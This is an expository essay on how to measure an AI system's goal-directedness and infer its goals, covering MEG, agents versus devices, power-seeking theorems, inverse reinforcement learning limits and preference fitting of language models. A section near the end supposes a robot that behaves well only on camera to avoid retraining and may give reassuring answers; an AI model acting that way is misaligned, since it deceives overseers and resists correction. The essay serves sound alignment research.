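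The other experiment used perfect agents and made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to two, three and four squares along each edge from the corner. As the goal grew, the score for the actual reward went from 37.8 to 21.4, 16.8 and 18.9. Success on an easier task is weaker evidence that a system is trying to succeed. But the score with an unknown goal stayed between 32 and 36, because the agents always went to the nearest part of the goal, so their behaviour fitted a narrower goal than the one they had. Anyone who treated the best-fitting utility function as the agents' own goal would have concluded that they cared about particular squares, when any rewarded square would have satisfied them.

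### Pursuing a goal or its opposite

A mouse that runs away from the cheese 80 per cent of the time scores 0.28 bits for the goal of getting cheese, the same as a mouse that runs towards it equally often. The scores match because β can be negative, and the model then gives the worst actions the highest probability. MacDermott and colleagues prove that multiplying a utility function by any non-zero number, including a negative one, leaves MEG unchanged. They defend this on the grounds that consistent failure is no more likely to be an accident than consistent success. They also give a simple correction, which is to make the score negative whenever the system does worse than a random policy.

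The correction seems essential for safety research, because an optimiser that works to harm people should not get the same score for the goal of helping them as one that works to help. The uncorrected measure has the same problem when the goal is unknown, since "wants cheese" and "wants no cheese" tie for the highest score. The sign of β, or the correction, shows which goal the mouse is pursuing.

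*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) compares a language model's performance on a task with the performance that its capabilities would allow. A score of 0 means random performance, 1 means full use of its capabilities, and a negative score means worse than random. For example, a model that is bad at measuring blocks won't build the tallest possible tower, but it can still score 1 by doing its best. This usefully separates lack of effort from lack of ability. But the examiner sets the goal, and can't tell from a low score whether the model has a different goal or none.

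### What we choose to measure

MEG avoids Shah's trick only if we leave the system's own actions out of the goal. Consider the coin string again, and suppose that it contains fifteen heads and that a machine prints it every time. If we allow goals about the exact string, the machine scores the full 30 bits. If we allow only goals about the number of heads, the best we can do is to suppose that it wants fifteen. There are about 155 million strings with fifteen heads, so guessing the right one still takes 27.2 bits, and the score is only 2.8. A machine that prints thirty heads scores 30 bits either way. (On Kosoy's measure it scores about zero, because printing heads is easy.)

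Somebody therefore has to decide in advance what the system's goal might concern. MacDermott and colleagues note that measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it outputs would not be very informative. But if the system's goal concerns something nobody included, the score may be misleadingly low.

The paper also proves that a system with a distant goal will look goal-directed towards nearer ones. Suppose an agent can affect next week's events only through what happens tomorrow. Its score for goals about tomorrow is then at least as high as its score for goals about next week. This helps us detect goal-directedness without watching for a week, but it is less helpful for finding out what the agent ultimately wants, because a goal about the means can predict the agent's behaviour as well as a goal about the end.

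Arghal and colleagues similarly argue that as AI systems become more capable, good behaviour becomes weaker evidence of good goals, because helpful behaviour may serve some other goal. They also caution that the current evidence for deliberate scheming is limited and often anecdotal. MEG can't settle from ordinary behaviour whether a system's helpfulness serves another goal. It measures how well a goal predicts behaviour in the situations that arise, and two almost identical policies can get very different scores if one early decision leads them into different situations.

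### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, ask whether a system has a goal at all by comparing two ways to describe it. A *device* is a rule that gives an output for each input, such as "if it is colder than the setting, start heating". An *agent* is a system that we describe by what it optimises, such as "keep the temperature close to the setting". A thermostat is a borderline case because the two descriptions are about equally simple. A falling stone is clearly a device, since saying that it wants to reach the ground doesn't explain the shape of its path. The network that picks moves for the Go program AlphaGo is better described as an agent, even when it reacts to each position without searching ahead, because "it wants to win at Go" is far shorter than the enormous list of numbers that makes up the network.

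They start by giving each kind of description a probability of one half. Bayes' rule then gives

P(agent | behaviour) = *M*_g / (*M*_g + *M*_d),

where *M*_g is the average probability of the observed behaviour over all possible goals, and *M*_d is its average probability over all possible devices. In both averages, simpler descriptions can have more weight.

The experiments use a triangle that moves around a grid containing red, green, blue and magenta balloons, with one possible goal for each balloon. A device chooses the triangle's direction based on its last move and whatever is in front of it. With 24 such situations and four directions, there are 4²⁴ possible devices, not counting those that make random errors.

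Suppose the triangle moves right ten times, straight towards the red balloon. We don't know how reliable an agent would be, so Orseau and colleagues average over every error rate from 0 to 1. If red is the goal, the probability of ten correct moves is then 1/11. Red is one of four equally likely goals, so the probability of these moves from an agent is about 1/44 (the other goals add little). For a device, averaging over every way it might respond to an empty square gives a probability of 1/286. The probability that the triangle is an agent is therefore 87 per cent. By the same reasoning, a triangle that keeps following the walls looks more like a device, because heading for a balloon would not explain its path.

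The probabilities of the separate goals indicate what the agent probably wants, whereas the probability of being an agent is only a degree. In one version of the method, the goal probabilities can also change during a single path, because an agent can switch from one balloon to another. But the method can only choose among the goals on its list, so if the triangle wants to reach an unmarked square, it may appear to be a poor balloon-seeker or a device.

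The method can also confuse a goal with its opposite when there are only two actions. An agent that wants cheese but has an error rate of 1 always runs away from it, and the method treats error rates of 0 and 1 as equally likely. Avoiding the cheese ten times out of ten is therefore exactly as strong evidence that a mouse wants it as reaching it every time. With four directions the problem mostly disappears, because a very unreliable agent could make any of three wrong moves. Giving low error rates more weight would also help.

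Orseau and colleagues ran into a version of the wrapper objection too. If their devices include all programs, they include a program that takes any goal and pursues it. Describing an agent as a device then adds only the length of this program. If that length is 10 bits, the probability of being an agent can never exceed 1,024/1,025, however long we watch. Penalising computing time largely removes the cap, but it can then make everything look like an agent, because the penalty applies to devices' computation but not to agents' planning. Orseau and colleagues suggest compensating with a larger penalty on goals, for instance by doubling the number of bits counted for each goal. This looks like an adjustment made by hand, and the results will depend on it.

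### Measuring from a frame of reference

All of these methods depend on choices that the observed behaviour doesn't settle. Abel and colleagues argue that this is unavoidable, and that we can measure a system's agency only relative to a *reference frame*. A reference frame consists of four choices: where the system ends and its surroundings begin, which variables to use when we ask what caused an action, what counts as meaningfully pursuing a goal, and what counts as adapting.

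The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick. The person can use it to act or to feel their way, so whether we count the stick as part of the person might depend on the activity. Similarly, if a neural network chooses actions, we could draw the agent's boundary around the entire network or only its last few layers. Whether a system adapts also depends on the frame. A fixed policy responds to its inputs, so it adapts if any change in output counts, but not if adapting requires changing its response to the same input.

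Rajcic and Søgaard's stronger view, that goal-directedness has no objective measure, doesn't follow from frame-dependence alone. Speed also depends on a frame of reference, but physicists can measure it and convert the result from one frame to another. Nobody has given a similar conversion rule for agency. Abel and colleagues offer a philosophical argument rather than a proof, and leave the exact definition of a frame and how to choose one to future work. Kosoy's measure comes closest to such a rule, since changing the programming language changes its program-length version by at most a constant. By contrast, adding a single variable to MEG's list of possible targets can raise the score from almost nothing to the maximum.

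### Scoring an agent by the means it gains

Jessica Taylor suggests a measure that doesn't require us to infer the goal. Taylor's rough definition is that an agent is intelligent to the extent that it tends to achieve *convergent instrumental goals*, which are goals that help with a wide range of final goals. For example, energy is useful for making both paperclips and staples, so an effective maximiser of either would collect the energy of stars. Other common examples are staying alive, gathering information and keeping one's options open. We judge the agent over many possible environments, so that one with a good strategy doesn't lose credit for bad luck.

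This measure would give the paperclip maximiser and the staple maximiser similar scores without anyone needing to know which was which. It gives only a degree of optimisation and doesn't identify the goal. It also measures something that matters to everyone else, since people need energy and materials too.

The measure works badly for goals that need few resources. A system whose goal is for a lamp to be blue at noon may only have to press a switch. A machine might solve a logical formula that random guessing would solve once in 2¹⁰⁰ tries, and then turn itself off. It would have shown 100 bits of optimisation power on its own goal but gained no energy. Conversely, a bloom of algae gathers a great deal of energy without any planning. Averaging over environments doesn't fix this, because the lamp system would ignore spare energy in almost all of them.

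Taylor accepts some of these consequences. An agent whose goal is to die as soon as possible would score very low, as would one too impatient to build up resources before using them. A commenter pointed out that resources matter only if the agent has a later move to use them on. A system that answers a single question and deliberately gets it wrong may be very capable, but it has no reason to collect energy. Taylor agreed that such cases might need another measure, and she does not regard her definition as final.

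Another problem is deciding what counts as a convergent goal. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, represents ignorance about an agent's goal with a random utility function that doesn't favour any outcome in advance. Suppose an agent can either keep a choice between two outcomes or settle for a third. Each outcome is equally likely to be the agent's favourite, so keeping the choice is better for two thirds of random goals. Tarsney concludes that there is some truth in the idea that power is a convergent goal.

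He also proves that no convergent goal can rank all of an agent's options. Suppose there are three possible outcomes, and one option brings about the first for certain while another gives even odds of the second or third. If under most goals one outcome is very good and the other two are worth little, the gamble is better for about two thirds of those goals. If under most goals one outcome is very bad and either of the others is fine, the certain outcome is better for about two thirds. Neither assumption favours any particular outcome, but they lead to opposite conclusions about which option is more useful. Tarsney thinks power is a better guide to the behaviour of agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power, because taking it serves so many different goals.

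The philosopher David Thorstad is more sceptical. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), he separates the claim that resources would help most agents from the claim that most agents would pursue them. For example, he could use more money, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. A still stronger claim is that agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently.

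Taylor's measure doesn't depend on that last claim, because it scores agents rather than predicting disaster. But it does assume that capable agents pursue resources. Of two equally capable agents, the one with scruples will take less and so appear less intelligent. Thorstad discusses a model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares in which an agent divides its resources among regions of the universe, and drains any region it doesn't care about if the resources are useful elsewhere. An agent that cared about every region would leave more of them alone, and so would score lower on Taylor's measure.

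Thorstad also objects that the theorems assume almost nothing about the people who design AI systems. Designers might train a system to avoid taking more resources than it needs. He cites Dmitri Gallow's finding that, without assumptions about designers, only a few goals are convergent: keeping options open, preserving one's current goals and leaving less of the future to chance. Energy is not on this list. If Gallow is right, a measure based on energy works only for systems whose goals call for energy, and we can't identify those systems without knowing something about their goals.

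A high score on Taylor's measure is still a useful warning if we have ruled out cases like the algae. A low score is not very reassuring, because it might come from a weak system, a capable one with modest wants or scruples, or a capable one that has not yet had a chance to gain anything.

Taylor proposes measuring intelligence first and looking for goals afterwards. We would compare agents that are built in the same way and score equally well, and ask what else makes a difference to their effects. For the paperclip and staple maximisers, the difference is what they finally make. Taylor suggests that a mouse's brain may contain learned estimates of how good each situation is, rather than a final goal. These estimates would mix the value of food with the value of a path that leads to food.

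## Why behaviour alone does not fix the goal

Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of methods for inferring an agent's goal from its behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a *reward function*, which gives a number for each action in each situation, and looks for a policy that collects as much reward as possible over time. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that would make the observed policy optimal. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who wrote one of the first papers on it in 2000, recognised that this problem has too many solutions. If the reward is zero everywhere, every policy is optimal, so zero reward explains any behaviour. They proposed choosing the reward function under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This excludes zero reward, under which no policy beats any other, but it adds no evidence about what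 the agent wants.

Some of the remaining ambiguity is harmless, such as the shift and positive scaling that preferences leave undetermined in any utility function. More evidence removes other ambiguity, as when Langosco and colleagues moved the coin in CoinRun. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, identify a kind that further observation can't remove. An agent may be bad at getting what it wants, and we don't know in advance how bad, or in what way.

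### A planner and a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann describe an agent as a reward function and a *planner*, which turns the reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. We can observe only the policy, so we have to infer both the reward function and the planner from it. Armstrong and Mindermann wrote about inferring human preferences, but their argument applies to anything with a policy.

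Suppose a robot can put a mug on the shelf or drop it on the floor, and it always uses the shelf. Suppose also that it wants mugs either on the shelf or on the floor. A planner determines what the robot would do for each of these goals, so there are four possible planners. A competent planner does what the robot wants, a contrary planner does the opposite, a third always uses the shelf, and a fourth always uses the floor, whatever the robot wants.

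Four planners and two goals make eight pairs, and four of these fit the behaviour. The robot may want mugs on the shelf and be competent, or want them on the floor and be contrary. It may also have the planner that always uses the shelf, in which case it could want either. Two of the four pairs have the shelf as the goal and two have the floor, so if we thought all eight pairs equally likely beforehand, we learn nothing about the robot's goal by watching it.

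Any policy is compatible with any reward function, because we can always pair the reward function with a planner that ignores it and follows the policy. More data doesn't help, since Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows the entire policy and understands the environment perfectly.

This matters to anyone who acts on the inferred goal. If an assistant helps our robot by shelving mugs, and the robot wanted them on the floor, the assistant has done as badly as possible. Tossing a coin for each mug would lose only half of the available reward, whichever goal is right. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues showing that no policy can guarantee a better result. For any policy, there is a reward function on which it falls short of the best policy by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

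### Why simplicity does not help

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that preferring simpler explanations doesn't rule out "It wants mugs on the floor and always gets it backwards", though we would normally reject it as contrived. They measure the simplicity of a pair by its description complexity, the length of the shortest program for it.

Their proof assumes that we write the programs in a reasonable language, in which a few basic operations are short. One operation applies a planner to a reward function to get a policy. Another reverses both the planner and the reward function. The others turn a policy into a planner that ignores rewards, or into a reward function that gives 1 for doing what the policy does and 0 for anything else. Let *c* be the most bits that the necessary combinations of these operations can add to a program.

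Now take any pair that fits the behaviour, including the true one. Its program gives us the policy, because we only have to apply the planner to the reward function. From the policy, we can build three *degenerate* pairs:

- a planner that ignores rewards and follows the policy, with a reward of zero everywhere
- a planner that always takes the largest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for doing what the policy does
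- a planner that always takes the smallest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for doing what the policy does.

Writing *K* for description complexity, (*p*, *R*) for the pair we started with and *D* for any of the degenerate pairs, we have

*K*(*D*) ≤ *K*(*p*, *R*) + *c*.

The true pair is therefore at most *c* bits simpler than the degenerate ones. Reversing both the planner and the reward function also gives a pair with the opposite goal and nearly the same complexity. For example, "it wants to lose at chess and always picks the worst move for losing" is hardly longer than "it wants to win and always picks the best move".

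Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, and argue informally, that a sensible account of a human being is much more complex than the degenerate ones, so a preference for simplicity would favour the wrong answers. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security number changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A complete policy already records what people pay, but to split it into a planner and a reward function, we must also decide how much of each price is preference rather than bias. People from different cultures make such judgements differently, and so does the same person at different times, which suggests that the policy doesn't contain the answer.

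The conjecture is less convincing for machines. If engineers build a chess program from a search procedure and the goal of winning, that pair may also be the program's shortest description. A preference for simplicity could then favour the true pair, but by at most *c* bits. The same kind of cap applies in Orseau and colleagues' comparison of agents and devices.

One response is to penalise complexity differently. If we penalise only the reward function's complexity, zero reward is the simplest choice. If we penalise only the planner's, a planner that takes the largest immediate reward needs just a few lines of code. We could require the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that we can still meet this requirement by using one degenerate pair in some situations and another in the rest.

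Penalising computing time doesn't help either. A planner that looks for the largest immediate reward would ordinarily have to run the policy once for each possible action to see which one gives the most reward, but a short wrapper can recognise this kind of reward function and run the policy just once.

Kosoy's definition of goal-directed intelligence excludes contrived rewards, but it counts something as a goal only if the policy is good at achieving it. This assumes that the planner pursues its goal competently. If a robot wanted mugs on the floor but its planner worked against that goal and put them on the shelf, the definition would imply that the robot wanted them on the shelf.

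### Inferring the goal and the power together

Suppose the robot puts all ten mugs on the shelf, and each mug would otherwise have had an even chance of ending up there. If the robot wants as many mugs on the shelf as possible, it has shown 10 bits of optimisation power. If it wants as many as possible on the floor, it has shown none, because every outcome is at least as good as this one. If its reward is zero everywhere, it has also shown none, because all outcomes are equally good. We can't measure the robot's power without deciding what it wants, and that decision affects the result.

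A wrong estimate of an agent's skill can make a wrong estimate of its goal seem to fit its behaviour, and vice versa. Suppose the robot puts seven mugs on the shelf and drops three, all of which were chipped. If it wants every mug on the shelf, it has done moderately well, scoring 2.5 bits because the chance of getting at least seven there was 176 in 1,024. If it wants whole mugs on the shelf and chipped ones on the floor, it has sorted all ten correctly, scoring 10 bits. An observer who assumes that the robot is highly skilled will interpret every slip as a preference, and one who has the wrong goal in mind will interpret deliberate choices as slips. For example, someone who assumes that a chess program is trying to win will think it is weak when it is losing to a child on purpose.

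In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky proposes inferring an agent's goal and its optimisation power from part of the evidence and testing them on the rest. This works for the chipped mugs, because a clumsy robot given another batch will drop some whole mugs and a robot that sorts them won't. It can't distinguish a competent robot that wants the mugs on the shelf from a contrary one that wants them on the floor, because the two behave identically with every batch.

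If two descriptions of the robot agree about everything it would ever do, we can reasonably treat them as the same goal when we only want to predict its behaviour. To measure its power, we still have to choose between 10 bits and none. One convention is to count reliable results as successes. This works for the perfectly contrary planner, but not for an agent that is good at some things and makes systematic mistakes at others.

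### Assuming that the agent is nearly rational

Almost all inverse reinforcement learning assumes a particular planner. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) lists three common choices: the agent is optimal; it is *Boltzmann-rational*, favouring better actions as the Boltzmann optimiser favours better outcomes; or it maximises its reward plus a bonus for being unpredictable. Armstrong and Mindermann call such choices *normative assumptions*, because they define what counts as reasonable behaviour and we can't learn them from observation alone. They argue that people must share such assumptions, since we often agree about what other people want and when they are being irrational.

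Training removes AI systems that perform badly, but this does not justify the assumption, because training selects only on behaviour. A contrary planner with the opposite goal earns the same reward as a competent planner with the right one, and a system that makes a particular mistake can survive training if the mistake reduces its reward only slightly.

Skalse and Abate work out when a wrong assumption about the planner is harmless. They call a model of the planner robust to an error if using the model still yields a reward function equivalent to the true one. "Equivalent" could mean, for example, that the two functions rank all policies in the same order. They prove that if a model recovers the reward correctly when its assumptions hold, then it is robust to an error if and only if the real agent behaves as the model predicts for some reward function equivalent to the true one.

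Suppose we model an agent as Boltzmann-rational, and it is twice as consistent as we assume. It then behaves as our model predicts for an agent whose rewards are twice as large. Doubling every reward doesn't change the order of the policies, so we still learn the right goal. But if the agent is contrary, favouring actions with lower reward, it behaves as our model predicts for an agent with the opposite reward function, and we infer the opposite of its goal.

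Ordinary biases can also mislead us. Suppose our robot can shelve one mug now or two mugs in a minute, and it values each mug equally. It is so impatient that a reward in a minute is worth only 30 per cent of the same reward now. The two later mugs are therefore worth 0.6 of a mug to it, and it takes the one now. If we assume that a minute's delay reduces a reward by only 10 per cent, we will conclude that the robot values two mugs at less than 1.11 mugs, so it hardly cares about the second. Watching it make the same choice a thousand times will only make us more confident. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work by Owain Evans and colleagues showing that repeated mistakes mislead methods that treat human errors as random.

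*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that it is unrealistic to ever remove all ambiguity and all errors of this kind, except perhaps in very narrow domains. We therefore need to know which ambiguities matter for a given purpose.

### Which ambiguities matter in new situations

Observing the agent in many environments can help if we already know how it plans. Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh showed that we can find an optimal agent's reward function, up to shift and positive scaling, if we see what it does under every possible rule for how actions lead to results. But observing more environments does not help us identify the planner, because Armstrong and Mindermann's competing pairs of planner and reward function produce the same behaviour in every environment.

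Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate the difficulty with a poker player, Alice, who has a strong hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win money and judge from the cards that she probably will. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and judge from his confidence that he holds the one hand that beats hers. We could find out by watching her play when she knows Bob's cards, but only if we assume she plays sensibly for whichever goal she has. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that Alice's decision procedure might also reveal her goal, provided we can tell what its parts represent.

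If we know the planner, we can say exactly what remains uncertain. Skalse and Abate, building on earlier work by Joar Skalse and colleagues, prove that two reward functions rank all policies alike in a given environment if and only if we can turn one into the other by combining three kinds of change. One is multiplying every reward by a positive number, which leaves the ranking the same in every environment.

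*Potential shaping* gives every state *s* a number Φ(*s*), and changes the reward for moving from *s* to another state *s′* by adding

γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*),

where γ is the *discount factor*, which determines how much less a reward is worth one step later. In effect, the agent receives a bonus for entering a state and pays it back on leaving. Over a whole run, everything cancels except the number for the starting state, which the agent can't change. For example, we could pay the robot for every step towards the shelf and charge it for every step back. This would make the reward function look as if the robot enjoyed approaching shelves, but it wouldn't change which policy was best in this kitchen or any other, as long as the discount factor stayed the same.

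*Redistribution* changes the rewards for the different results of an action while keeping their average the same. This is harmless only while the probabilities of those results stay the same. Suppose a robot can keep a ball, which is worth 0.2, or drop it down a chute that sends it left or right with equal odds. Under one reward function, left is worth 1 and right is worth 0, while under another, each is worth 0.5. Dropping the ball is worth 0.5 on average under both, so we can't tell which reward function the robot has from what it does at the chute. If somebody adds a lever that chooses the side, a robot with the first reward function will always choose left, while a robot with the second will be indifferent.

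Even without the lever, the measured optimisation power can differ between the two reward functions. Suppose the three results are equally likely at baseline, and the robot always drops the ball, which lands on each side half the time. If left is worth 1 and right is worth 0, a ball on the left scores 1.58 bits on Yudkowsky's measure and a ball on the right scores 0, for an average of 0.79. If both sides are worth 0.5, the ball scores 0.58 bits wherever it lands. The gain in expected reward over the baseline is about 0.17 on both reward functions, so measures based on expected utility are safer here.

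Redistribution also lets us change the reward for anything that can't happen in the environment where we observe the agent. For an unsafe optimiser, the reward we most want to know may be the one for disabling its off switch. If the system can't reach the switch during testing, every possible value of that reward fits its behaviour in the tests.

These results assume that we can compare all policies. If we know only which actions are best, we know even less about the agent's goal, because any rewards that keep the other actions inferior would fit the same best actions. We therefore can't tell how the agent ranks the outcomes it avoids.

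Kosoy replies that we may need only to serve the goal, not identify it. Skalse and Abate draw a similar distinction between using inverse reinforcement learning to imitate an agent and using it to learn what the agent wants. If an agent is already optimal, we can serve its goal in the same environment by copying what it does, and the ambiguities don't matter. With an unsafe optimiser, however, we want to predict what it would do with new options, not serve its goal. Reward functions that matched in testing can lead to different behaviour when the agent has those options.

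### Experiments on language models

Researchers have recently applied these methods to language models, usually by fine-tuning a model with a known reward, trying to recover that reward from the model's answers, and comparing the two. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) did this with two small models, of 70 million and 410 million parameters, trained to write less toxic text. They paired non-toxic text from each trained model with toxic text from its original version, and adjusted a reward function until it scored the non-toxic text higher.

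The recovered reward functions classified sentences as toxic or non-toxic with 84 per cent accuracy for the smaller model and 89 per cent for the larger. When Joselowitz and colleagues retrained the original smaller model with the recovered reward, the probability of toxic output fell from 12.4 to 6.2 per cent, compared with 6.7 per cent after training with the true reward. For the larger model, it fell from 23.7 to 22.3 per cent with the recovered reward and to 22.2 per cent with the true reward.

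These figures are limited evidence about the models' goals. The researchers used toxicity to choose the pairs, so the method's input already contained information about the goal it was meant to recover. The recovered rewards also classified toxic text slightly better than the true reward did, so they can't be exact copies of it. Accuracy at classifying toxic text is therefore a poor measure of how well the method recovered the reward.

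Training produced 60 reward functions for the smaller model, and Joselowitz and colleagues show eight that performed similarly well but assigned quite different rewards. Some mainly penalised toxic text, while others mainly rewarded harmless text. Joselowitz and colleagues regard this ambiguity as a strength, because practitioners can choose the version that suits their needs. That makes sense for training another model, but we still don't know which version, if any, describes the first model.

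Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, try to measure the ambiguity by estimating a probability distribution over reward functions instead of choosing one. They update the distribution in five rounds as more pairs of answers come in. In tests on a model with a billion parameters, the distribution narrowed in every round. The log determinant of its covariance matrix, a measure of its spread, was −196 with a single round and −897 with all five.

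The narrowing made the estimated reward more useful for training. A model trained on the reward estimated after the first round learned to avoid toxic words by drifting off topic, repeating itself and breaking off abruptly. Training on rewards from later rounds avoided these problems and reduced toxicity about as much as training on the true reward did.

The distribution that Bou and colleagues infer covers only reward functions that are weighted sums of fixed features of the text, and their method assumes that the fine-tuned model tends to write answers it prefers. If we assumed instead that it tends to write the answers it likes less, the same data would give a distribution with the same spread but with the sign of every weight reversed. Their method therefore reduces the uncertainty about the reward given a planner, but it can't reduce the uncertainty about the planner.

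In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model with 7 billion parameters using each of five known reward models. For each prompt, they took one answer from the fine-tuned model and four from the model before fine-tuning, and trained a network to score the fine-tuned model's answer highest. If fine-tuning makes answers more likely in proportion to the exponential of their reward, this network recovers the reward, up to a constant for each prompt. The rank correlation between the recovered and true rewards ranged from 0.81 to 0.89, and both rewards ranked the same answer higher in 84 to 88 per cent of pairs. They then trained new models on the recovered rewards. GPT-4 preferred the new models' answers to those of the models trained on the true rewards 46 to 49 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean it could not tell them apart.

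This is good evidence that the method can recover a training objective. Beigi and colleagues accept that several reward functions can produce the same policy, and say they need only one that explains how fine-tuning changed the model's behaviour. Explaining the change is easier than finding the model's own goal. A tendency that the model had before fine-tuning, and that fine-tuning didn't change, affects both sets of answers equally, so the comparison can't reveal it. The key-collecting habit that Arghal and colleagues observed could be such a tendency.

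All three experiments used the training objective as the correct answer, because nobody knows what a language model's own goal is. But on the CoinRun training levels, a reward for reaching the coin and a reward for reaching the end would explain the agents' behaviour equally well. A method that recovered the training objective would pass the test and still be wrong about the agents' goal. The largest model in these experiments had 8 billion parameters, so it is also unclear how well the methods work on today's leading systems.

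Potential shaping affects language models too. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) shows that, under standard assumptions, training a model to copy example answers is a form of inverse reinforcement learning. The log-probability the trained model gives each *token* (a word or part of a word) is a reward for the task plus a shaping term. Over a complete answer, the shaping terms cancel except for one that depends on the prompt. We can therefore use log-probabilities to compare the model's rewards for two complete answers to the same prompt, but not to find its reward for each token.

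### An agent that acts differently when watched

Some language models appear able to tell when somebody is testing them. Suppose our robot can too, and it puts chipped mugs in the bin when a camera is on and on the shelf when the camera is off. If we see only the recordings, we have no evidence about the rewards that apply when the camera is off, however many recordings we watch. This is the same problem as with the off switch that the system can't reach.

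Seeing both kinds of behaviour helps, but we are still uncertain about the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss a similar case, in which someone manipulates a person into acting differently, and ask whether the person now wants something different or wants the same thing but can no longer pursue it. Our robot might want chipped mugs binned only during recordings. It might always want them on the shelf, but have a fault that the camera triggers. Or it might always want them on the shelf, but bin them on camera because people would otherwise retrain it.

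The last possibility is the most worrying, because the robot would be behaving well to protect a different goal. We could test for it by convincing the robot that nobody will act on the recording. If it is avoiding retraining, it should start putting chipped mugs on the shelf again. If the camera is triggering a fault, the robot's behaviour should not change. But the test works only if the robot believes us and we are right about how it plans.

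Suppose the camera is on for one chipped mug in five. An observer who doesn't realise that the camera matters will see the robot choose the shelf 80 per cent of the time and conclude that it has a mild preference for the shelf, which it pursues unreliably. In fact, the robot never makes a mistake. Its score on MacDermott and colleagues' measure of goal-directedness is 0.28 bits per mug if we consider only goals about where the mug ends up, but 1 bit if we also allow goals that depend on the camera, because we can then predict every choice.

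## Asking a system about its goals and looking inside it

We could ask the robot in the last section why it bins chipped mugs only on camera. But if the camera triggers a fault, the robot may not know the reason, and if it bins the mugs to avoid retraining, it has the same motive to give a reassuring answer. An answer is also an action, so the ambiguity between planner and reward applies to it too. Still, we can ask a language model about thousands of situations that we could never stage.

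### Fitting a utility function to a model's choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models to choose between two outcomes at a time, drawn from 500 short descriptions such as receiving a kayak, a 10 per cent fall in global poverty, or some AIs gaining citizenship in Japan. They labelled the outcomes A and B, asked which the model would prefer, and told it to reply only with "A" or "B". In most experiments they asked each question ten times, and they swapped the order of the options. Since 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, an algorithm chose which pairs to ask about, favouring those whose two outcomes seemed close in utility.

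To turn the choices into utilities, they assumed that the utility of each outcome varies randomly around a fixed average, following a normal distribution. The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is then

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²)),

where μ is an outcome's average utility, σ² is its variance, and Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*. If the averages differ by 1 and the variances add up to 1, the model should choose *x* 84 per cent of the time. Fitting means finding the averages and variances that best match the observed choices. One outcome is therefore far above another if the model chooses it very consistently.

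Mazeika and colleagues also asked about gambles, such as even odds of $100 or nothing, which matters because consistency isn't obviously the same as strength of preference. In more capable models, the utility fitted to a gamble was closer to the average utility of its outcomes, which it should equal under expected utility theory.

The larger models were also more coherent. A model that prefers a kayak to a horse, a horse to a parrot, and a parrot to a kayak has cyclic preferences, which no utility function can represent. If a model chose between each pair at random, a quarter of all sets of three outcomes would form a cycle. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent did. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

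GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Mazeika and colleagues say that the model may deny valuing some nationalities more than others if asked directly, so fitting preferences to many choices can reveal a pattern that a direct question misses.

But we can't tell from a coherent set of answers whose preferences they express. Mazeika and colleagues also told a model to answer as various politicians, and fitted utilities to those answers in the same way. The utilities for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.13 for Sanders and Donald Trump. One model can therefore produce several plausible utility functions, depending on whom it is imitating. When nobody tells it to imitate a politician, the fitted utilities might describe the model's own goal or that of the helpful assistant its developers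 trained it to play.

### Changing the question

If fitted utilities describe a goal, they shouldn't depend much on how we ask the question. Mazeika and colleagues tested this by translating their questions into six other languages, rephrasing them, changing their punctuation and spelling, relabelling the options, and putting the questions in the middle of long programming tasks. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini stayed highly correlated across these changes.

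Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found much less stability when they gave five leading models 180 questions from international opinion surveys. They reversed the order of the answers, or asked for the full text of an answer instead of its number. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often moved a model's answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between different countries' answers. Listing the answers in reverse could therefore change which country a model appeared to resemble most.

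These findings are compatible, because Mazeika and colleagues average over both orders of the options. They found that when GPT-4o chose between $3,000 and a car, it picked option A, whichever that was. It consistently preferred $10,000 to the car and the car to $1,000. They interpret always picking A as how the model expresses indifference when it has to choose, and averaging turns this into a 50 per cent preference for each option. With averaging, the fitted utilities predicted other choices much better, which is good evidence for this interpretation.

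Averaging doesn't help if the model would decline to choose when given the option. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer that they had no preference or that it depended, instead of choosing. Each model gave one of these answers to between 48.2 and 100 per cent of the questions about its stated preferences. Khan and colleagues report that the main findings of *Utility Engineering* did not replicate when a model could say it was indifferent.

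It is hard to know whether it's better to force a choice or to allow "it depends" as an answer. A person who doesn't care which of two meals they get might always choose the one with the shorter name, and a fitted utility function would record this as a preference. But developers train models to be tactful about moral and political questions, so "it depends" may hide a preference that a forced choice would reveal. "It depends" can also be the right answer. If a robot's goal is for mugs to be wherever people can easily reach them, it can't rank the shelf against the table until we tell it who is in the kitchen.

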